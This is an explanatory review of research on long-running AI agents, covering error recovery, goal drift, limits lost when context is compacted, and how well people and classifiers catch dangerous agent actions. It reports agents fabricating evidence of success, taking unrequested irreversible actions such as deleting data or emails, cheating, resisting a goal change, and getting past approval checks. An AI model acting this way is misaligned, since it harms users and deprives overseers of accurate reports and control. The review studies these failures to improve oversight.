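Zhao and colleagues also studied 610 successful runs, which allows a comparison with the failed ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). But the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, while it did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of the failed ones. Agents can clearly use contrary evidence, though easier tasks may also produce signals that are easier to act on.

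There are other reasons to treat the 95 runs cautiously. No human checked a sample of Claude's annotations, although the step it chose as the error's origin was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs where both existed. The systems are older and answered questions and wrote programs in isolated environments. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so they provide no evidence about irreversible harm.

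Some of the failures weren't mainly caused by the agents. A text search of one set of 58 runs found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

### Fine, or badly derailed?

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative to steady decline is a bimodal pattern, in which some runs go well and others derail catastrophically. Their main evidence is Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in February 2025. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop, and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up. The models tested are now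 old, so the results don't show how often current agents derail.

Clustered errors would push outcomes towards such a split. An agent with the two error rates that Rahman and colleagues measured in software work would make mistakes on about 4.8% of its steps. If those mistakes were independent, it would complete 28 steps without error 25% of the time. Because they cluster, it does so about 43% of the time, and the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer runs.

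But there is also plenty of evidence of runs that fall between clean success and sudden failure. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the trouble built up gradually, and most successful coding runs included an error and a recovery. Pass-or-fail scoring also sorts runs into two groups regardless of what happens within them. The evidence for clustering is good, but the claim that outcomes are generally bimodal relies too heavily on one benchmark and its early results.

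Even a partial split makes the average a poor guide. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 in nine runs out of ten and loses $5,000 in the tenth, for an average gain of $400. A rule that stops any run once it has lost $500 would raise the average to $850, as long as it doesn't stop runs that would have recovered. Limiting the loss in the bad run helps the principal more than modestly improving the other nine.

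### When to review, and who should do it

These studies support an early review, as did the small experiments by Luo and Ding, but they suggest it should focus on the agent's assumptions. In 58% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause, at 31%, followed by a lack of knowledge at 24% and neglect of a stated requirement at 15%. A reviewer who looks only for visible faults will usually find nothing at step 7. Comparing the agent's plan and assumptions with the original request is more likely to expose the problem.

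A principal can't schedule that review for 18% of the way through a run, because nobody knows how long the run will be. It makes more sense to review when the agent first settles on a plan, and again before its first change outside its own workspace. At that point, correcting a false assumption may still require only discarding some work. If a long job has several distinct parts, each new plan is a reason for another review.

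Early reviews can't replace later checks. After half of the decisive errors in coding runs, the agent had at most one step left before it could no longer recover on its own. About 26% of failed runs included fabricated evidence of success, and most of the fabrication began at or after that point. Someone therefore has to verify the final result without relying on the agent's report.

Irreversible actions need their own approval gates because they can occur even in runs that pass every test. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions across their runs. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space. In one run that counted as a success, the agent freed space on a full disk by deleting the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

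Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun the tasks with such a reviewer. Zhao and colleagues tested an AI monitor that read partial runs without knowing how they ended. Of the runs that were already past recovery, it detected 18% when given just the task's name and 29% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before the run was past recovery.

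Judging complete runs is easier, but the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms remains. In tests on software tasks by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 32% of the failed runs and 17% of the sound ones. None of the six models tested identified the exact first mistake in more than a third of the long coding or computer-use runs. A much smaller model trained for the purpose did better. Using it to help choose among several attempts raised success on one terminal benchmark from 82% to 90%.

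A reviewer is likely to do better with the original requirements and the means to run tests than with a transcript alone. The planted-error experiment also suggests starting a reviewing model with a clean context, free of the agent's earlier mistakes. A long repair is one useful trigger for such a review. In the coding runs, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. Agents that kept repairing the wrong problem accounted for 39% of the steps wasted after recovery had become impossible. After perhaps ten steps on the same fault, the harness could pause the agent and have the reviewer diagnose the problem afresh.

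## Experiments on goal drift and forgotten instructions

Suppose an agent is tidying a user's inbox under an instruction to delete nothing without approval, but it deletes twenty messages the user never approved. The agent may have made a mistake, such as applying an approval to the wrong folder. It may have forgotten the instruction, because it is no longer in the text the agent works from. It may have adopted a new goal, such as emptying the inbox, when the user only wanted suggestions. Or it may have kept the right goal and still had the instruction in its text, but deleted the messages because that was the quickest way to finish.

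The deletions would look the same in the log in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Restating the limit helps an agent that has forgotten it but does little for one that overrides it. Removing the agent's permission to delete works whatever the cause. To test whether an agent has forgotten a limit, a researcher can restore the instruction and repeat the run from the same point. If the deletions stop, the missing instruction was the cause.

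### A trading agent under pressure

In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then traded through a series of quarters, each with new prices and a new budget. It also received news articles and emails from stakeholders that contained arguments for a competing goal, such as profit, but no instructions to switch goals.

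Every stock suited one goal or the other, so the researchers could score drift from the trades alone. They compared each run with a baseline without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second score measured inaction, the agent's failure to sell unwanted stocks.

When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most in the profit version. A firmer prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its only goal, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift under the milder prompt may therefore have come from a judgment that the stakeholders' concerns counted, which a human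 fund manager might well share.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal, then notice when it had reached a target and switch back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the profit phase filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at buying the right new ones. These scores are now dated, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later models.

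Arike and colleagues' search for a cause has held up better. They first replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the original instruction could not explain it. Then they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. They conclude that agents increasingly copy patterns in their own history as it grows, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The second test is also better evidence of copying than of a changed goal, because an agent that copies gibberish can't place any trades and so automatically gets the maximum drift score.

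### Drift that passes from one agent to the next

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test in March 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models showed essentially no drift under the same kind of pressure for 30 steps. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps and gave its history to each of the newer models, which ran it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently got the fund back on course, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-step detour of the kind Arike and colleagues used.

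Many of the models that failed after the detour put each new budget into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it looks more like leaving a predecessor's mistakes uncorrected than adopting its goal. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly in the prompt that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

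The effect was weaker in a second setting, a simulated emergency room where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed it to rank by medical need. Most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's history there. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a portfolio. (This setting also shows what a drift score leaves out. An agent that began treating the sickest patients first would score badly, though many people would prefer it to the one that held its goal.)

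Inherited drift matters because long projects often change hands. A harness starts a fresh agent when the context fills up, a coordinating agent passes half-finished work to another, or a company switches to a newer model midway. In the trading test, newer models that took over from a weaker one often failed to correct its course, which a principal might expect them to do. All of the newer models had held the goal under the same pressure when they started from a clean history. Planted errors had a similar effect in the running-total experiment, where they lowered accuracy.

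A safer handover would give the successor the original goal and limits, the current state of the work, and a list of earlier actions that still need correcting, with as little of the old transcript as possible. Menon and colleagues didn't test such a handover, and whoever writes the note may leave something out.

### Limits lost in a summary

Agents write themselves notes like these whenever the harness compacts their context. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish goal drift from a loss of accuracy and name compaction as one way an agent can lose its safety limits. They cite an experiment by a different Chen.

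Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a standing rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After some other work, the models received a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, no model complied. After one compaction, they complied 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. Models that had never received the rule complied 47% of the time, so compaction undid roughly two thirds of the rule's effect.

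Much of that range came from differences in how well the models wrote summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. In a broader comparison that included deliberate attempts to make the summary drop the rule, agents never broke a rule that stayed in the summary but broke 38% of those that were dropped. The rules most at risk were specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions models usually refuse anyway, such as wiping a production database.

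Chen made the summaries very short, which exaggerates the loss. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. The test also ended with someone directly asking for the forbidden action, whereas an agent on a long task more often comes across it unprompted.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent still obeys a user's limit after compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The agent, built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when the user only prompted it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. The summary had kept the limit in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared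 with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

In one of these sessions, the summary also described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions. The agent followed this summary, so one bad paragraph caused it to both forget a limit and adopt a new goal.

Wang and colleagues put the average survival rate for limits at 17%, but mostly for small open-weight models summarising conversations that the researchers had stitched together. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) looked at 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction. The 81% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what to leave alone.

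This is likely because the next step matters more than a prohibition in a summary meant to keep the work moving. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature by rereading its files, but an instruction not to touch something usually exists only in the conversation.

Agents lose more of their instructions over a long run, because each summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues had frontier models rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the models were instructed to keep the user's constraints in each summary. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted nearly all three. The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same however often the harness compacted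 their work, so a principal who judged a run by its results would have no sign that the rules were missing.

Even so, agents sometimes break rules they haven't lost. Salle and colleagues found that when agents cheated, they started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in context. An agent that is already cheating may also have little reason to restate the rule in its summary, so the cheating may cause the rule to be lost.

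### What turns a lost limit into a violation

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of losing a limit from the effect of having the opportunity to break it. Their agents did ordinary office and engineering jobs in simulation, and every job had a permitted way to finish. The researchers varied whether the summary kept the limits, whether the tools allowed a forbidden action, and whether the agent was under time or performance pressure. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, across 1,200 runs of five models.

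| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits kept | 0% | 9% |
| Limits removed | 0% | 55% |

Pressure made less difference. With the limits removed and the forbidden action available, it raised violations from 49% to 61%.

In ten further kinds of job, all with pressure and a forbidden action available, agents without the limits committed violations in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, the figure fell to zero. On four of these jobs they also compared two kinds of summary. Agents whose summaries kept the limits committed no violations, while agents whose summaries omitted them did so in 87% of runs. (The researchers chose those four jobs because they had produced many violations, so 87% is higher than a typical job would give.)

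Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the limits, so their figures measure what happens after an agent loses a limit, not how often that occurs. An agent also isn't disobeying a limit it no longer has. In one job, the agent was supposed to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live system, then wait for the release owner's approval. Without that condition in its summary, it carried out the restoration, as a new employee with the same notes might have.

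The 9% is harder to excuse because those agents could see the limits. It also shows why the "unavailable" column is the most reassuring part of the table. If a violation would be irreversible, the principal should withhold the permission so that safety doesn't depend on what a summary contains.

### Keeping limits outside the summary

Many limits can't be turned into permissions because they depend on context or on the user's taste. The simplest remedy is to repeat them, but repetition alone is weak. When Wang and colleagues restated the limit right after compaction, sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because the agent was still working from a summary that misdescribed the job.

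Storing the limits separately works better. Chen had the harness copy each rule word for word into the context after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions in a separate test, so repeating the rules didn't make them overcautious. Someone or something must identify the rules first, and Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any constraint to a running list. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and on questions that tested whether a model would respect them, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

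An agent's list of limits also has to be kept up to date. A user who says "delete nothing yet" may later say "go ahead", and an agent that keeps only the first message will stop for no reason. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which, once the facts had changed, agents that only added to their memories were less accurate than agents with no memory. The review also describes memories that keep a claim but lose the restrictions attached to its source. In the tests it cites, this led to unauthorised actions, which stopped when each memory was labelled with its authority.

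The review also suggests, on thin evidence, that rewriting the context causes the loss and that shortening it without rewriting is safer. The review cites a study in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many coding problems as summarising them, but Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules. Chen found that cutting off the oldest messages was the worst method tested, with violations in 38% of runs, while always keeping the oldest message prevented the violations. Whether the passage containing the limit survives matters more than how the context is shortened.

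Harnesses also differ in what they tell the agent about the summary. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares the notices in several coding tools. One notice states only that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation, while Claude Code's warns that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. An agent with that location can check the transcript for a forgotten limit before taking a risky step, but only if something prompts it to look.

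### Incoherent, or aimed at the wrong goal?

An agent that copies its history or loses an instruction can do harm without having a consistent goal of its own. An agent that consistently pursues a goal nobody gave it would be more alarming. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure becomes more common as tasks get harder.

They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is how far the average response is from the right one, and variance is how much the responses scatter around their average. In the simplest version,

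error = bias² + variance,

and "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent should spend $100 on supplies. If it spends $120 every time, its squared error is 400, all of it from bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it spends $80 half the time and $120 the other half, its average is exactly right. The squared error is again 400, but all of it now comes from variance, so the incoherence is 1.

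The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the latter result was less clear. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

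The paper drew quick criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that it uses "incoherence" in a technical sense that differs from the ordinary one, and that its experiments don't justify its conclusions about future alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them, allows other explanations. Models may reason longer about harder questions. Comparing attempts at the same question removes that problem, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning leads models astray, since an attempt may run longer because it has already gone astray.

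Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. If error falls from 40 to 10 while incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, variance falls from 20 to 8, but the remaining failures are harder to predict. This makes for a weaker objection from a reader commenting on RobertM's post, who found the premise implausible given how quickly METR's time horizons are growing.

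The criticism about future alignment is the strongest, because the measure is based on outcomes and reveals little about goals. An agent that wanted to avoid shutdown might try a different method in every run, and this variation would count as incoherence. Conversely, in the restoration job, agents without the approval condition committed a violation in all 25 runs, which counts as a perfectly coherent failure even though they were pursuing the goal they had been given. In the inbox experiment, losing a limit led to deletions in only some sessions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

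The division into bias and variance can still help a principal decide when to compare several plans. If an agent's errors vary from run to run, comparing several independent plans will expose many of them. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence. But if every plan starts from the same faulty summary, the plans may all agree and all be wrong. The comparison also has to happen before any irreversible step, such as sending an email.

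### Steadiness and redirection

If an agent holds its goal over a long run, then in Holmström's terms its bias doesn't grow as the task gets longer, so the principal can allow it a wider range of choices and review it less often. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction, and that drift currently helps limit the damage when an agent's goal is bad.

In one test, each agent pursued profit for 15 steps before researchers edited its system prompt to call for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched.

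On this evidence, a model can be both steady and open to correction, at least when its goal comes from a prompt. GPT-5.1 was the steadiest model in the study and had no trouble changing course. Qwen3-235B did have trouble, and it was also among the models most prone to inherit another agent's drift. Following the history too closely would explain both failures. The results might differ for goals that a model acquires in training, which neither trading study tested.

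An agent also has to recognise who is entitled to redirect it. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, a user message contradicted the system prompt. The GPT models always kept to the system prompt, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude mostly followed the user. Which response is right depends on whether the user has the authority to change the goal, and the principal should settle that before a long run begins.

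The researchers changed the goal silently, by editing the prompt at the top of a long history. A principal who changes a running agent's goal would do better to announce it in a new message, have the agent state its current goal and limits, and check what it does next. The statement alone isn't enough, since several models in the trading tests identified the right goal and still left the wrong stocks in the portfolio.

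## Experiments on human approval

The rule for placing an approval gate depends on *q*, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. The payment example assumed a *q* of 90%. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large experiment that measured *q* for people approving a coding agent's commands, and the result was far below 90%.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Approving the prompt did no harm, because the command never ran.

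Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode, a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused.

Those counts also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. The testers caught six, or about 5%, of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Using both kinds of review would have caught 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

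Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all the earlier ones were harmless. But fatigue may not explain all of it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

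Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to everything. These approval rates are less informative than how often users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

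Some prompts are hard to judge even for an attentive reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Because these reports cover only failures, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they suggest that better prompts would help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns that repeated approval may come from habit or delivery pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission to approve the next request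 automatically.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains which actions the classifier reviews. It doesn't review file reads and searches, because they change nothing, or actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. It also skips edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later through version control. It reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Reversibility therefore already helps determine which actions the classifier reviews.

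The classifier compares each action with what the user has authorised, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own initiative as unauthorised. If a user asks an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the local copies. It uses the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first flagged.

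When an action is blocked, the run continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the limit. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns control to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

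The fast pass alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Auto mode has since become the built-in default for interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, but the company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

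### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that agents could run longer without interruption. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which removes only part of that concern. The testers also had no stake in the code, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could hurt anyone. A developer with access to a live database has more to lose and a better idea of which commands should be run on it.

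In another respect the test was easy, because the command was clearly dangerous, while real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for people guarding their own systems against obvious disasters, and too high for subtle mistakes. The classifier probably had an advantage too, because a command swapped in from outside is unlikely to match anything the user asked for. Even so, auto mode would have let 11% of the commands through, as the programmer Simon Willison points out.

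Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. For each session, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

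These percentages are weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they were doing. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions and six serious incidents, all of them flagged. If the pipeline flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions in total, serious incidents make up 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, even though the two modes are equally safe. A fair comparison needs the rate of harm across all sessions, or per hour of agent work, in similar jobs.

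Automatic review did much worse in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that fell outside the permitted scope, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. But the benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools contained the rule that made the action wrong, so a human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess.

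The researchers then added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent could delete only development files belonging to one user and one project. On the same 132 actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took the statements from the benchmark's answers, so the statements were more complete than most users' instructions would be. The Claude Code sample was also small and its results were noisy. Repeated checks of the same 24 actions produced 10, 13 and 16 misses. Still, a principal can improve both the agent's behaviour and the review of it by writing down whose files, which systems and what kinds of change the task covers.

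Even when the scope was stated, Codex's checker approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, and it usually did so because it judged their effects to be small or reversible. Small or reversible effects are a good reason to let an agent choose its own methods, but they don't give it authority over another person's files.

### When people see fewer and clearer requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people outside software did considerably better than Anthropic's testers. The 113 participants supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

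The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave people frequent reminders to pay attention. Refusal rates varied greatly by action. In this group, 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some people were probably glad to have the call made, so counting their approval as a failure of oversight understates how well people protected themselves.

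A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked for review, including all seven that overreached. They blocked 53.9%, so there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group set standing rules in advance. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask or could never act. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. A rule to ask first only postpones the decision. In this simulation, "never" would have stopped every unwanted reading of private information without blocking any of the required work,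 but only 10 of the 35 people in the group chose it for that category. They reported feeling just as much in control as the others. (Yan assigned some of this group after the initial randomisation had ended, but the result was similar without them.)

Developers' own reports suggest that those who review code carefully are not much more careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the respondents who said they checked most or all of the agent's code carefully, 61% also reported frequently approving at least one kind of action with little scrutiny, compared with 67% of the rest. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.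 This second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

The developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to examine the agents' requests less closely. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the direction of the relationship matters more than the exact percentages. If the pattern holds, approval gates are least effective for the agents with the most discretion.

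### What these catch rates are worth

In the payment example, an error has a one in a thousand chance and would lose $100,000, so a review prevents an expected loss of $100 times *q*, which has to exceed the cost of the review. The measured catch rates give very different values:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer assumed in the example | 90% | $90.00 |
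| Auto mode, planted commands | 89% | $89.00 |
| Auto mode, 52 real overreaching actions | 83% | $83.00 |
| People outside software, simulated day | 59.6% | $59.60 |
| Testers, planted commands | 13.6% | $13.60 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about $5.00 |

The tasks differed, so the table can't be used to rank the reviewers, but it shows how much the decision to use a gate depends on the catch rate, *q*. At $20 per review, a gate pays for itself only when the potential loss exceeds about $22,000 with a catch rate of 90%, $147,000 with 13.6%, and $400,000 with 5%.

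A hurried click that takes ten seconds of a person's time at $100 an hour costs about 28 cents, not $20, so it is well worth requiring even if it prevents only $5 of expected loss. A low catch rate is therefore a poor argument for abolishing prompts on large payments. The greater danger is that a principal treats the click as a careful review and gives the agent permissions the principal would otherwise withhold. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the expected loss remaining after review is $86.40 per payment, rather than the $10 that would remain after a careful review.

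Having a person check everything the classifier has passed would add very little under the conditions of Anthropic's study. The testers' six extra catches come to 0.57% of the dangerous commands, or 57 cents per payment. A principal would do better to reserve human attention for a few actions that could cause very large losses, and to give the reviewer enough time and information to judge them. Reducing the number of prompts won't be enough, since the testers caught only 17% even early in a session.

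### Approving plans, checking finished work and answering questions

Instead of approving each action, a reviewer can approve a plan before the agent starts. This replaces dozens of small decisions with one and can expose a false assumption before it causes damage. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, although they may have rejected many of them because they preferred a different design, not because they found an error.

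When people edit an AI assistant's plan, they can improve a flawed one but also make a good one worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and planning trips. Some participants could edit the plan, some could step in while the assistant carried it out, some could do both and some neither. One flawed plan combined two payments into a single step, and editing raised success on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. On another task, which began with a good plan, the assistant succeeded in 95% of cases when nobody edited the plan or stepped in, and in 75% when people could edit only the plan.

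Participants often trusted flawed plans because they looked plausible, and being involved didn't make their trust more accurate. Even a correct plan can go wrong in execution. On a travel task, the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and letting people intervene at that stage raised success from 6% to 23%. The models were much weaker than today's, so these success rates are out of date, but plausible plans are still hard to judge.

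Checking finished work lets the agent run without interruption, but it comes too late for irreversible actions, and people miss many problems even when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the basic checks, and the researchers had told participants that those checks didn't guarantee correctness. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the work met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

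Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence was. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. A recent failure also seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The second figure comes from six people, which is too few to measure how long alertness lasts but enough to justify studying it.

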